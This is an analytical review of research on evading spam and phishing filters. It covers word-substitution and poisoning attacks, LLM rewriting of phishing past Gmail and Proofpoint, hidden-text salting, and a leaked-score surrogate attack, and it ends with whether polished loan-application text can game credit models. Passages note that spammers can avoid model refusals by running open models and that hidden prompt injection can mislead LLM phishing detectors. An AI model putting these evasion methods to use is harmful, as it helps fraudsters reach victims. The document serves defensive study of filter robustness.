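A spammer who knows all the ratios can combine the two methods. Adding "meeting" and swapping "prize" for "gift" each divide the odds by ten, so two changes are enough to bring the probability down to 85%.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues analysed this situation as a game in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). They point out that most data mining methods assume the data doesn't change in response to the classifier, which is false for spam. In the game, each change carries a penalty for the spammer, who looks for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that gets a message through. The filter's designer can anticipate this by making the filter consider how likely a message that only just passes is to be a lightly disguised version of one it would have blocked. The example at 85% is two small edits away from one at 99.8%, so such a filter might still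 block it.

The weakness of this approach is that it assumes the spammer knows the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), called that unrealistic and studied attackers who have to work out what they need by probing the filter. They measured the cost of a disguise as

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᴬ|,

where xᴬ is the spammer's original message, x is the disguised one, and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. If the features record which words are present, a replacement counts as two changes, because one word disappears and another appears.

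If every change costs 1, the spammer can delete "prize" and add "meeting" at a cost of 2, which lowers the example's score to 74%. But without "prize", the reader can't tell what there is to claim. To rule this out, deleting "prize" has to cost much more than adding a stray word.

### Good word attacks

In Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, also from 2005, the attacker only adds words typical of legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek tested the attack against a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, a form of logistic regression. In a passive attack, the spammer gets no feedback and has to guess which words will help. In an active attack, the spammer sends test messages and sees which ones the filter blocks.

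Passive attacks depend heavily on the list of words used. *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters* (Karlberger, Bayler et al., 2007) reviews three kinds.

Adding random dictionary words mostly fails to get spam past a filter. Many of these words are rare in legitimate mail, so the filter treats them as neutral or even suspicious. In the example above, a word that is equally common in spam and legitimate mail adds 0 to the total, so adding a hundred such words would not change it.

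Words that are common in legitimate mail work better than random words, but estimates of how many a spammer needs range from 50 to Lowd and Meek's 1,000. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reports that neither random nor common words worked against naive Bayes in Lowd and Meek's tests. This is probably because many common words, such as "your", are also common in spam.

The best passive list contains words that are common in the language but uncommon in spam. About 150 words from this list were enough to get half of the blocked spam past either filter, compared with about 30 words in an active attack.

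Even 30 extra words may be more than the spam message contains, and a block of unrelated words is itself a sign of spam. Karlberger and colleagues mention an algorithm, Bayesian Noise Reduction, that detects such blocks.

If the filter also learns from the spam it receives, added words can poison its training data. An attacker who controls 1% of the training messages can make SpamBayes, a free filter, block so much legitimate mail that it becomes unusable. A well-informed attacker can also keep a specific expected email, such as a rival's bid, out of the inbox 90% of the time. Virus Bulletin describes two countermeasures: ignoring common words and moving the spam probability of any easily guessed word towards a neutral 0.5.

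### The word substitution attack of 2007

Karlberger and colleagues replaced incriminating words instead of adding innocent ones. For each word in a message, they calculated

P = s / (s + h),

where s is the word's frequency in spam and h its frequency in ham. In the worked example, this gives 95% for "prize", 86% for "free", 80% for "claim" and 60% for "your".

A spammer can't normally see these numbers for someone else's filter, so the attack works only if different filters learn similar ones. Karlberger and colleagues checked this indirectly by measuring how quickly the vocabulary of spam changes. They listed each month's 100 most frequent words in three archives of spam from 2006, which held over 500,000 messages in total. On average, about 80 of one month's top 100 words were also in another month's top 100, and about 94 were in its top 200. The vocabulary therefore changed slowly enough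 for a spammer to use last month's probabilities.

They trained SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, on about 18,000 spam and 12,000 legitimate emails, and read the probabilities from its database. The attack then had four steps:

1. It picked out every word with a probability above a threshold of 60% or 80%.
2. It identified the word's part of speech and looked it up in WordNet, which returned synonyms and more general terms, such as "motor vehicle" for "car".
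3. A second program tried to work out which sense of the word the message used.
4. The attack replaced the word with the candidate least associated with spam, or with a random one. Random choices produce more varied messages, so a filter takes longer to learn the new words.

One version also disguised letters in very incriminating words that had no better synonym, for example by writing "1" for "i".

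The test used 100 spam messages from May 2007. Karlberger and colleagues removed the headers except for the subject line, converted the messages to plain text and corrected any words that the spammers had already garbled. They ran two filters themselves, SpamAssassin and DSPAM, and sent the messages to a new Gmail account. These are the numbers of messages, out of 100, that got through:

| Version | SpamAssassin | DSPAM | Gmail |
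|---|---|---|---|
| Original words | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Words above 80% replaced | 30 | 46 | 22 |
| Words above 60% replaced | 31 | 53 | 23 |
| Words above 60% replaced at random | 32 | 54 | 21 |
| Words above 60% replaced, some letters disguised | 32 | 56 | 23 |

The best version more than doubled the number of messages that got past DSPAM, which relied mostly on word probabilities. It got only seven more past SpamAssassin and eight more past Gmail.

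The attack did work against the part of SpamAssassin that scores messages by their words. This part gives each message between −2.599 points (ham) and 3.5 points (spam). The attack cut the share of messages with the highest score from 30% to 2% and raised the share with the lowest score from 10% to 25%.

SpamAssassin adds a message's word score to points from other tests and marks the message as spam once the total reaches 5. Some messages got more than 10 points for a single link to a known spam site. Even the lowest possible word score would have left such a message above 7. To get it through, the spammer would have had to change the link rather than the wording.

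The attack also had trouble finding good replacements. At the 60% threshold, it tried to replace an average of 36 words per message and found fewer than two synonyms per word. For 23% of the words it found none, and brand names such as "Viagra" have no synonyms. Some replacements were absurd, such as "nexus" for "link" and "locomote" for "go". In a message about a diet product, "weight loss results" became "weight passing results", although most of the other changes were reasonable. Karlberger and colleagues suggest producing several versions of a message and having a person pick one that reads well. With random replacements, there were 992 versions of the average message to choose from.

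Disguising letters made almost no difference. It got one more message past SpamAssassin, three more past DSPAM and none past Gmail.

### Attacks on neural filters

Neural filters don't simply add up a fixed amount for each word, but early ones had a similar weakness. They had a fixed vocabulary, so a misspelt word became an "unknown" token and the filter lost the evidence it carried. In 2018, DeepWordBug exploited this with small changes to letters, and cut accuracy on the Enron emails from 99% to 40%. (This collection combines mail from employees of the energy company Enron with spam from other sources.)

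That result is now mostly of historical interest. DeepWordBug used the filter's scores to decide which words to misspell. Chen and colleagues later attacked a spam classifier using only its decisions, and their attacks almost always failed.

More recently, *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2026; preprint 2025) compared many kinds of edit in attacks on the same six neural-network filters. Five of them learned only from the emails: an LSTM, an LSTM with attention, a convolutional network, a simple fully connected network and a small transformer. The sixth was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that had already learned from a large amount of other text.

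The researchers used three collections of email and kept a fifth of each for testing:

| Collection | Spam | Ham |
|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | 2,400 | 6,954 |
| Enron | 17,171 | 16,545 |
| TREC 2007 | 50,199 | 25,220 |

They used three methods to choose which words to change. The first, called the replace one score, replaces each word with an unknown token and measures the effect on the LSTM's output. This took hours. The second, called spam weights, submits each word to the LSTM on its own and records how spam-like the LSTM rates it. The third uses the weights from an attention layer, which indicate how much a network relies on each word. The last two each took less than a minute.

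The attacker therefore chose the words with one network and used them against all six, so most of the tests were transfer attacks. These are the accuracies on the Enron emails when the attacker used spam weights to choose words amounting to 3% of the corpus:

| Filter | No attack | Unknown tokens | Words deleted | Synonyms | Letters inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.56% | 55.38% | 65.35% | 96.34% | 64.43% |
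| LSTM with attention | 99.08% | 76.32% | 80.49% | 97.42% | 79.88% |
| Convolutional | 98.90% | 88.82% | 77.58% | 97.14% | 77.11% |
| Fully connected | 98.40% | 81.08% | 79.58% | 96.83% | 79.36% |
| Transformer | 97.17% | 85.60% | 85.66% | 96.57% | 85.41% |
| DistilBERT | 97.31% | 55.38% | 81.26% | 93.82% | 63.67% |

The LSTM probably did so badly because it had also supplied the spam weights. DistilBERT's result is more surprising, but it varied a lot between collections. With unknown tokens, DistilBERT still classified 96.90% of the SpamAssassin emails correctly and 98.57% of those in TREC 2007, although the attack covered only 0.3% of the TREC corpus.

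For most of the filters, inserting letters into words did about as much damage as deleting the words, as we would expect if a filter can't use a misspelt word. Swapping neighbouring letters did less damage, lowering the LSTM's accuracy to 85.11%.

On these emails, spam weights weren't the most effective way to choose words against every filter, though Hotoğlu and colleagues conclude that they consistently are. With unknown tokens, the replace one score lowered the fully connected network's accuracy to 74.88% and the convolutional network's to 81.17%, further than spam weights did in both cases.

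### Did the spam get through?

A filter loses accuracy when it lets spam through or blocks legitimate mail, but only the first helps a spammer. Hotoğlu and colleagues attribute the large drops in accuracy under spam weights to spam getting through, but their own counts suggest that the filters were blocking legitimate mail instead.

Nearly all of the LSTM's new mistakes were in one group of 3,247 emails. It misclassified 39 of them before the attacks, 228 after synonym swaps and 3,006 after the attack with unknown tokens. Depending on whether this group is spam or legitimate mail, the unknown-token attack either got 93% of spam past the filter or made the filter block 93% of legitimate mail.

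On Enron, the two classes are too similar in size to settle the question. But the SpamAssassin test set had 1,391 legitimate emails and 480 spam, and the matching group there has 1,394. The TREC 2007 test set had 5,044 legitimate emails and 10,040 spam, and the matching group has 5,073. The study's figures for recall, which is the share of spam that a filter catches, also add up only if the other group is the spam. The group of 3,247 is therefore almost certainly ham, which gives these results on Enron:

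| Filter and attack | Ham blocked (of 3,247) | Spam let through (of 3,497) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no attack | 39 | 58 |
| LSTM, spam weights, synonyms | 228 | 19 |
| LSTM, spam weights, unknown tokens | 3,006 | 3 |
| Fully connected, no attack | 37 | 71 |
| Fully connected, spam weights, unknown tokens | 1,271 | 5 |
| Fully connected, replace one score, unknown tokens | 11 | 1,683 |
| Convolutional, no attack | 40 | 34 |
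| Convolutional, replace one score, unknown tokens | 9 | 1,261 |

On this reading, the attack that lowered accuracy the most did not help a spammer, because the LSTM labelled almost everything as spam and let less spam through than before. The replace one score did help, getting 48% of spam past the fully connected network and 36% past the convolutional one.

Part of this makes sense, because the researchers altered legitimate emails as well as spam, and a legitimate email looks more suspicious without its innocent words. But removing incriminating words from spam should let more of it through, not less. The labels may have been swapped during the experiment. The LSTM's fall to 55.38% is therefore poor evidence of how much spam would reach an inbox.

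The finding that synonyms caused few mistakes is more reliable, because it holds whichever group is the spam. Across all six filters and all three ways of choosing words, synonyms caused mistakes on at most about a tenth of either group.

Other synonym attacks on neural filters may work better than this one did. Many of the chosen words had no synonym, so the attack changed few words. The researchers also didn't search for the synonym that would lower each filter's score the most, and Mozes and colleagues' tests on film reviews suggest that this search makes a big difference.

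### Would a message with missing words still work?

A spammer can't send an unknown token. The closest equivalent is a string that isn't in the filter's vocabulary, such as a nonsense word or a bad misspelling. The test with unknown tokens is best seen as simulating such strings, and it doesn't measure how they affect the reader.

In the invented message, the words that most strongly indicate spam are "claim", "free" and "prize". Removing them leaves only "your today", which makes no offer or request. The words that identify a message as spam are often the ones that make the offer, so an attack that removes them can easily make the message useless to the spammer.

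Misspellings are more practical, but only if they are mild. Hotoğlu and colleagues give the example of inserting letters into "localhost". Inserting 10% of the word's length produces "locialhost", which is easy to read. Inserting 30%, the level used for the figures above, produces "loscahblhost". A reader might work out one such word from context, but probably not a whole sentence of them.

Nobody checked whether readers could still understand the altered emails. Hotoğlu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to verify whether an altered email is still spam, and that some emails contain so many of the chosen words that the attack would be impractical. They also removed all numbers and links before training and testing. The filters therefore could not use links, which had led to so many messages being blocked in the 2007 test, and nobody could tell whether a recipient would still have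 had a way to respond.

Spammers don't need many responses. With a response rate of 0.001%, 50 million messages would lead to 500 sales. A spammer's sales depend on the number of messages delivered multiplied by the share of readers who respond. In the 2007 test, substitution raised the number of messages that got past Gmail from 15 to 23. If the clumsier wording had put off more than about 35% of the readers who would otherwise have responded, the original text would have produced more sales. Against DSPAM, where the number rose from 25 to 56, the spammer could have lost up to 55% of those readers and still made more sales than with the original text.

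## Can language models rewrite spam past filters in real use?

A language model can rewrite a whole message instead of swapping single words, so the spammer no longer needs a synonym for every suspicious word. In published tests on complete filters, including Gmail's, rewriting raised the share of spam or phishing that got through by roughly 5 to 20 percentage points. (Phishing emails impersonate a trusted sender to get passwords or money.) None of these tests measured whether the rewritten messages would still persuade readers. In real mail, security teams have documented a different trick, adding text or characters that the filter reads but the recipient can't see.

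### Rewriting spam for SpamAssassin

Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, tested rewriting on the spam in the SpamAssassin collection. They prepared two versions of each email. One kept its original headers, except for anonymised addresses and a new date. Headers are the lines that record where a message came from and how it travelled. The other version kept only basic headers such as the sender, recipient, subject and date.

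Josten and Weis sent both forms through SpamAssassin and kept the emails that it flagged. They then had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite the bodies in milder language and sent the new versions through the same filter. For comparison, they tried a simple dictionary attack, which replaced words from a list of over 750 typical spam words with milder ones.

| | Original headers | Basic headers only |
|---|---|---|
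| Spam emails sent | 2,361 | 2,091 |
| Flagged before any change | 1,457 (61.7%) | 189 (9.0%) |
| Rewritten versions that got through | 107 of 1,135 (9.4%) | 101 of 137 (73.7%) |
| Dictionary versions that got through | 6 of 1,457 (0.4%) | 0 of 189 (0%) |

The paper's headline figure of 73.7% comes from a test without full headers, in which SpamAssassin missed 91% of the spam before any rewriting. The 9.4% figure is a better estimate of what rewriting adds against a complete filter. Josten and Weis also report a success rate of 95.8%, which is even less useful because it includes the 1,902 messages that got through unaltered.

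The dictionary attack was a weak test of word substitution. It used a general list instead of the words this filter relied on, and the similarity scores suggest that most messages hardly changed. In 2007, Karlberger and colleagues targeted the words SpamAssassin relied on and got 7 of 75 blocked messages past it, or about 9%. The two tests used different spam and different versions of the filter, so the close match between their results is probably a coincidence. Still, it isn't clear that rewriting a whole message works better against this filter than well-chosen word swaps.

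Rewriting is cheap. It cost $2.45 for 1,443 emails, or 0.17 cents each. At a success rate of 9.4%, each text that gets through costs about 1.8 cents, and a spammer can send it to thousands of people.

Refusals are a slightly bigger obstacle. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about a fifth of the requests, and GPT-4o refused nearly 95% of the same requests. But other researchers did get GPT-4o to rewrite phishing emails, and a spammer can avoid a provider's rules by running an open model on their own computer.

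The spam was almost 20 years old, and Josten and Weis ran SpamAssassin with its default settings. They don't mention training the part that scores words, so their results may not apply to a filter that has learned from its users' recent mail.

### Rewriting phishing for Gmail and Proofpoint

Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Next-Generation Phishing*, tested filters that people actually use. They took 600 older phishing emails and had GPT-4o rewrite the subject lines and bodies. In one round the model got only instructions, and in the other it also got three examples. The researchers then sent the emails to accounts protected by Gmail's filter or by Proofpoint, a commercial email security service, and recorded which ones reached the inbox. They also tested SpamAssassin and several classifiers of their own. These are the numbers of phishing emails, out of 600, that each filter missed:

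| Filter | Original emails | Rewritten from instructions | Rewritten with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 11 (1.8%) | 41 (6.8%) | 117 (19.5%) |
| Proofpoint | 8 (1.3%) | 46 (7.7%) | 95 (15.8%) |
| SpamAssassin | 24 (4.0%) | 55 (9.2%) | 135 (22.5%) |
| Naive Bayes | 33 (5.5%) | 82 (13.7%) | 182 (30.3%) |

(The paper gives Gmail's final detection rate as 83%, but that divides by the wrong total. The counts give 80.5%.)

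The examples made less difference on a second set of 400 longer emails, mostly offers of large sums of money. Gmail missed 4 of the originals, 49 of those rewritten from instructions and 51 of those rewritten with examples. Proofpoint missed 1, 27 and 24.

This is the best evidence that rewriting works against live services, although both services still stopped about 80% or more of the rewritten emails. It is less clear how a real campaign would do, because the emails in the first set were at most 350 characters long, and Afane and colleagues don't describe the sending accounts or say whether the links still worked. Gmail also sent 27 of 600 legitimate emails (4.5%) to the spam folder. That error rate would be intolerable in everyday use, so the test conditions probably differed from those of ordinary mail.

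Language models used as filters had the same weakness. On the set of 400, GPT-4 missed 1 original email and 35 of those rewritten with examples, while Gemini missed 14 originals and 89 rewrites. Llama 3 flagged one storage warning partly because it tried to cause panic, but accepted the rewritten version because it offered a link "without creating a sense of urgency".

Training on rewritten emails raised the accuracy of a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, from a little over 80% to 94.4% on rewritten phishing. However, the training and test emails were rewritten in similar ways, and adversarial training usually works best against attacks like those seen in training.

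### Neural filters and language model detectors

*Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks Against NLP-Based Phishing Detectors*, a 2026 poster by Liu and Stirewalt from Washington State University, reports a similar effect on DistilBERT. They used a collection of about 82,000 emails and had a locally run language model rewrite phishing emails as polished business messages. The share that DistilBERT detected fell from 99.7% to 88.0%. Adding innocent words lowered detection less, to 95.9% when the words came at the start and 99.0% when they came at the end.

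Hotoğlu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails from scratch, then ran them through the six filters they had trained on the Enron emails. Five of the filters classified only 32% to 46% of the messages correctly, which is worse than guessing, while the sixth, DistilBERT, classified 71% correctly.

The published examples of the model's spam are blatant. One offers half-price goods with a free iPhone, and another congratulates the reader on winning a holiday in the Maldives. A filter that misses messages this obvious has probably learned patterns specific to the Enron collection instead of what makes a message spam. The study also labels missed spam and blocked legitimate mail inconsistently, so the result doesn't show how much of the spam would have reached an inbox.

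Training on old mail doesn't always fail this badly. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes a detector that had learned only from classic phishing and harmless mail. On 333 phishing emails that a language model had written for specific targets, it achieved an F1 score of 91%. (F1 combines the share of phishing caught with the share of alarms that are correct.)

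Newer language models also make mistakes when used to detect phishing. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3. The models reached up to 95% accuracy, but attacks that included rewriting and prompt injection succeeded 10% to 40% of the time.

The same study counts translation as an attack, but Claude Sonnet 4 caught more of the phishing when the emails were in Bangla instead of English (100%, up from 88.9%). It also flagged 30.6% of legitimate mail, up from 2.4%, which would make Bangla speakers lose a lot of mail without helping spammers. Every detection rate in the language test is either 88.9% or 100%, which suggests that the test included very few phishing emails.

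### Would the rewritten messages still work?

None of these studies tested the new messages on recipients. Josten and Weis told the model to keep every link and measured an average similarity of about 0.8 between the old and new texts. This score is some evidence that the subject stayed the same, but similarity scores can miss a reversed meaning and don't measure whether anyone would respond. Liu and Stirewalt state that their rewrites preserved the phishing intent but don't report checking this. Hotoğlu and colleagues' messages had no real offer behind them, so they had no purpose to preserve.

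Rewriting an email can weaken the attack, as an example from Afane and colleagues shows. The original email threatened to block the recipient's account within 24 hours, while the new version politely announced that an upgrade was available. It still asked the reader to click a link, so it could still steal a password, but it no longer gave a strong reason to click. Afane and colleagues argue that calm, professional wording earns more trust, which may be true, but they didn't test it.

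Rewriting could help the attacker even if it made the messages much less persuasive. In the experiment, it raised the number of emails that got past Gmail from 11 to 117. Even if each delivered message persuaded 90% fewer people, the attacker would persuade slightly more people in total than with the originals. This assumes that the gain would hold up in a real campaign.

### What a deployed filter checks besides the wording

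Most laboratory filters check only a message's text. A deployed filter can also check where the message came from and what it links to, which makes rewriting the text less useful. In Josten and Weis's results, SpamAssassin flagged 61.7% of the unaltered spam with its original headers, but only 9.0% when most of the headers were missing.

Sender authentication is one such check. A company can use a standard called DMARC to tell other mail servers how to treat messages that claim to come from its domain but fail authentication. Proofpoint points out that a chatbot can write an email but can't send it from the infrastructure of the company it impersonates. Proofpoint sells email security, so it has an interest in saying this, but the point is sound. DMARC doesn't stop a fraudster who registers a similar-looking domain or takes over a real account.

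Filters can also use a sender's reputation, based on how much spam has come from the same address or server before. They can compare links with lists of known phishing sites and open attachments in a safe environment to see what they do. Improving a message's wording with a language model doesn't affect these checks. User reports add evidence after delivery. If the first thousand recipients mark a message as spam, the filter can block the next million copies, however innocent the text looks.

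Laboratory attackers also tend to get more feedback than real spammers. Many word substitution attacks need a score after every edit, and a mail service seldom returns one. Usually the sender doesn't learn whether the message landed in the inbox or the spam folder. Public services allow somewhat more feedback, because anyone can open a Gmail account and send test messages to it, as Afane and colleagues did. Each test shows only whether that message passed, and a message that passes once may not pass when the spammer sends a million copies.

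### When Proofpoint's scores leaked

In 2019, researchers at the company Silent Break Security copied a filter, Proofpoint Email Protection, using the scores it wrote into email headers. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, describes how an attacker could collect these scores, train a surrogate model on them and use it to design messages that would score well.

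Outsiders could see the scores in bounce messages. If someone emailed a nonexistent address and the customer's own mail server returned an error message, that message could include Proofpoint's scoring details. An attacker could therefore send many different texts to invalid addresses and get a score for each.

According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, the researchers used what they learned from the copy to get emails past the live system. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* classifies the case as an exercise, so it isn't evidence that criminals did the same.

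Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepts that the scores leaked but disputes how much an attacker could gain from them. The copied score was an intermediate value that the product didn't use directly to block spam. Most customers also had a second engine, which updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, so a copy would soon be out of date. The company rated the flaw as low severity, 3.7 out of 10.

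These accounts are compatible if the researchers got past a system that lacked the second engine, or did so before that engine's rules were updated to catch their emails. None of the accounts gives the number of emails sent or the share that got through. The case shows that an attacker can copy part of a commercial filter when its scores leak, but not how well such a copy would work against a typical customer's filter.

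To prevent the bounce messages, Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail for invalid addresses before it reached their own servers. Customers could also remove the scoring details from the headers without making the filter less effective.

A separate case in PromptRiskDB shows why it helps to have several checks. Phishing websites fooled a model that looked for visual imitations of known brands, but other parts of the detection system identified the sites anyway.

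### Hidden text in real mail

A drawback of good word attacks is that recipients see the added words, but spammers can hide them. *Too salty to handle*, a report from Cisco's security research team, Cisco Talos, describes "hidden text salting", which the team monitored from March 2024 to July 2025. The sender uses the email's formatting code to make irrelevant text invisible to the recipient, but a filter that reads the code still processes that text.

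Talos gives examples from real messages. A scam that impersonated PayPal contained a hidden sentence thanking the reader for an order. A phishing email in English contained hidden French words, which led Microsoft's filter to misidentify its language. Another had invisible characters between the letters of a security company's name, so a filter that searched for the name might not find it.

Unlike a rewrite, hidden text leaves the visible message unchanged, so the attacker doesn't lose any readers. This may help explain why spammers use it. Filters can defend against it by removing everything the recipient can't see before classifying the rest. Talos recommends this, and also recommends treating hidden text as a warning sign in itself.

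Hidden content is an imperfect warning sign because legitimate senders use it too. Marketing emails often include invisible images that record whether someone has opened the message, and some contain separate layouts for phones and computers. Talos searched for common hiding methods in emails that its customers had reclassified over about a month in 2025, and found them far more often in spam than in legitimate mail. Reclassified emails aren't a random sample, so this doesn't show how common hidden content is in all mail.

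It also doesn't show how often hidden text works. Talos writes that inserting random characters between keywords makes campaigns much more successful, but it gives no figures and says the effect on email security is "underexplored". Talos did show that a small amount of hidden text could change how GPT-4o mini described the intent of a phishing email when the model received the email's full code.

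A language model that reads hidden text could also follow hidden instructions. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) found that this kind of prompt injection can mislead phishing detectors based on language models, including in tests with real phishing sites. The paper also looked for attackers already doing this but found no clear examples.

### How Gmail handles lookalike characters

According to Google (2023), attackers try to evade Gmail's text classifiers with invisible characters, stuffed keywords and lookalike characters such as the Cyrillic "а". Google built RETVec in response, a small model that converts words into numbers for the spam classifier. It works from a word's characters instead of looking the word up in a list, so it can handle any language and any misspelling. Google trained it on altered text using metric learning, which teaches a model to give similar numbers to related items,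 such as "free" and "fr3e". If this works, the classifier can apply what it has learned about one spelling to the other.

When Google replaced the previous method in Gmail's spam classifier with RETVec, the spam detection rate rose by 38% and the false positive rate fell by 19.4%. The classifier also used 83% less computing time on Google's AI chips.

Google doesn't give the detection rate before the change, but a rate that rises by 38% without exceeding 100% must have started below about 72%. Hotoğlu and colleagues cite a figure of 99.9% for the share of spam, phishing and malware that Gmail as a whole blocks. The RETVec result therefore probably describes the text classifier alone, with other checks catching much of what it missed.

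Google also does not say how much of the improvement came from catching deliberately altered text, and a better way of representing words could help catch ordinary spam too. The result is still valuable because it comes from a system in use, where attackers were free to choose their own methods.

### What email fraud costs

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The two categories closest to email fraud are phishing/spoofing and business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically poses as a manager or supplier and asks for a payment.

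| Category, 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | About $123,000 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | About $1,100 |

Losses from business email compromise rose from $2.77 billion in 2024, according to *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report*, a summary by the law firm Adams and Reese.

These figures don't measure how much money filter evasion costs. The FBI sorts complaints by type of crime, not by how a message reached the victim. A fraudster who writes from a supplier's hijacked account may get past the filter with an ordinary request for payment. Others may succeed because the victim's company had a poor filter, or because the victim opened a message in the spam folder.

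The figures for AI-related losses also don't show whether language models get spam past filters in real use. The FBI links $893 million of losses to AI across all types of crime. SOCRadar, a security company, reports that just over $30 million of this involved business email compromise, about 1% of that category's losses. The true share could be much higher, because victims often can't tell whether a language model wrote the message that deceived them. Even when one did, the fraudster may have used it to sound convincing or to write in a foreign language rather than to get past a filter.

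## Can the wording of an application change a credit decision?

The wording of an application usually can't change a credit decision, because most credit scores use no free text. Stevenson, Mues and Bravo explain in *Deep Learning for Micro and SME Credit Scoring* (2020) that personal credit models rely on structured data about borrowers' circumstances and behaviour. This data is plentiful and cheap, so lenders automate most personal loans.

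Wording can affect a credit decision when a model or a person reads the text. This happens in peer-to-peer lending, in loans to small businesses and, more recently, where lenders use language models to process whole applications. A neural network can also process a series of card purchases much as it processes a sentence.

### Who writes the text?

On peer-to-peer platforms, where individuals lend to each other, borrowers could describe their plans in their own words. An undated American Banker article, *Can words used in loan applications reveal creditworthiness?*, covers a study of over 18,000 requests from 2007 and 2008 on the US platform Prosper, and reports that few US lenders were using text analysis when it was published. *JevRisk* (2026) uses data on 546,018 loans from the platform Lending Club but leaves out the borrowers' descriptions because they are empty for loans from 2014 on.

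Small businesses often lack the records required for a personal credit model. According to Stevenson and colleagues, a financial analyst typically writes a report on the business and passes it to an assessor. The borrower can influence this report through what they tell and show the analyst, but the analyst chooses the words.

Language models can now help with this reading. *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) tested five models on 8,400 financial reports to see how they could help human underwriters of small-business loans. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* describes a Chinese lender whose model recommends whether to approve a loan, how much to lend and at what interest rate. A loan officer then interviews the borrower online and makes the final decision.

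Much of the research on language models and credit concerns documents that personal loan applicants don't write. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (Golec and AlabdulJalil, 2025) reviews 60 papers, and its examples of source texts include analyst reports, company disclosures and economic news.

### How much does text add to a default prediction?

Researchers usually score a loan-default model by its AUC. This is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

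Borrowers' own descriptions contain some information about default risk. Kriebel and Stitz, in *Credit Default Prediction from User-Generated Text*, found that even short texts on Lending Club improved predictions significantly. *Credit Risk Meets Large Language Models* (2024) trained BERT to predict default from descriptions on the same platform, then added BERT's score to the usual data given to a second model, which raised that model's AUC.

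Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling*, studied 4,172 loans to small farm businesses and found that loan officers' notes alone predicted default better than the structured data alone. They point out that text helps most when financial records are incomplete or out of date, so a lender with a long credit history for each applicant probably has less to gain from it.

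Wu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction*, tested whether a language model could make officers' notes more useful. They used 2,460 small-business loans that a Chinese bank made in 2008 and 2009, of which 60 ended in default. In February 2023, they gave ChatGPT each officer's note and asked it to list the factors supporting repayment and those that could lead to default. They then trained models on the original notes or on ChatGPT's versions. These are the results with BERT reading the text:

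| Information used | AUC | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Structured data | 0.616 | 0.086 |
| Officer's note | 0.629 | 0.205 |
| ChatGPT's version | 0.660 | 0.083 |
| Structured data and officer's note | 0.667 | 0.203 |
| Structured data and ChatGPT's version | 0.710 | 0.099 |

The score in the last column is higher when a model puts defaulters at the very top of its list of risky borrowers. Guessing would score about 0.024, the share of borrowers who defaulted. ChatGPT's versions raised the AUC but roughly halved this score, so the original notes seem to have been better for identifying a few clear defaulters. ChatGPT's versions did better when the bank was assumed to reject between 70 and 165 borrowers.

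These results depend on very few defaults. The test set of 738 loans should contain only about 18 defaulters, so moving one of them from the bottom of the risk list to the top would change the AUC by 1/18, or 0.056. That is more than the gain of 0.043 from using ChatGPT's versions. The paper's very narrow confidence intervals describe the average of 5,000 resampled results and can't make up for the shortage of defaulters.

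### Does polishing remove the signal or game it?

The ChatGPT study shows how much rewriting can change the clues a model relies on. It doesn't show what happens when applicants polish their own text, because the lender's side did the rewriting and the prompt asked for reasons why the borrower might default, which an applicant would be unlikely to request.

Officers wrote longer notes about borrowers who repaid (210 words on average) than about those who defaulted (164). ChatGPT wrote shorter notes about borrowers who repaid (354 words) than about those who defaulted (406). The word "repay" lowered the predicted risk in an officer's note but raised it in ChatGPT's version. A model trained on one kind of text could therefore predict risk badly from the other.

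Wu and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT's smoother language hid some differences between risky and safe borrowers. They also gave the model only part of each rewritten text, along with the structured data. The AUC was 0.662 with only the favourable factors and 0.706 with only the unfavourable ones. An applicant who asks a language model for the best possible case would presumably get mostly favourable factors, and the lender would lose the more informative unfavourable ones.

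Polishing the text of a loan application games the lender's model if only a few applicants do it, but removes a signal if everyone does. In an invented example, half of all applicants make spelling mistakes, and 10% of them default, compared with 4% of the careful writers. If a few careless writers have a language model correct their text, the lender treats them as 4% risks although their finances haven't changed. If everyone does it, the lender can't tell the two groups apart and has to treat every applicant as a 7% risk, so the careful writers lose their advantage.

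Earlier research gives some reason to expect that spelling and self-description can affect a credit decision. Wu and colleagues cite one study that used the share of misspelt words, among other features, to predict default, and another, from 2011, in which borrowers' descriptions of themselves as "trustworthy" or "successful" influenced lending decisions. A language model can correct the spelling and add self-praise in one step, without changing any fact about the loan.

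### Bank transactions as sentences

If an applicant is already a customer, the bank can look at how they spend. Each card payment carries a merchant category code, which gives the type of business, such as a chemist or a grocery shop. A neural network can treat these codes as words, with an embedding for each, and process a customer's payments in order, along with the amount and time of each payment.

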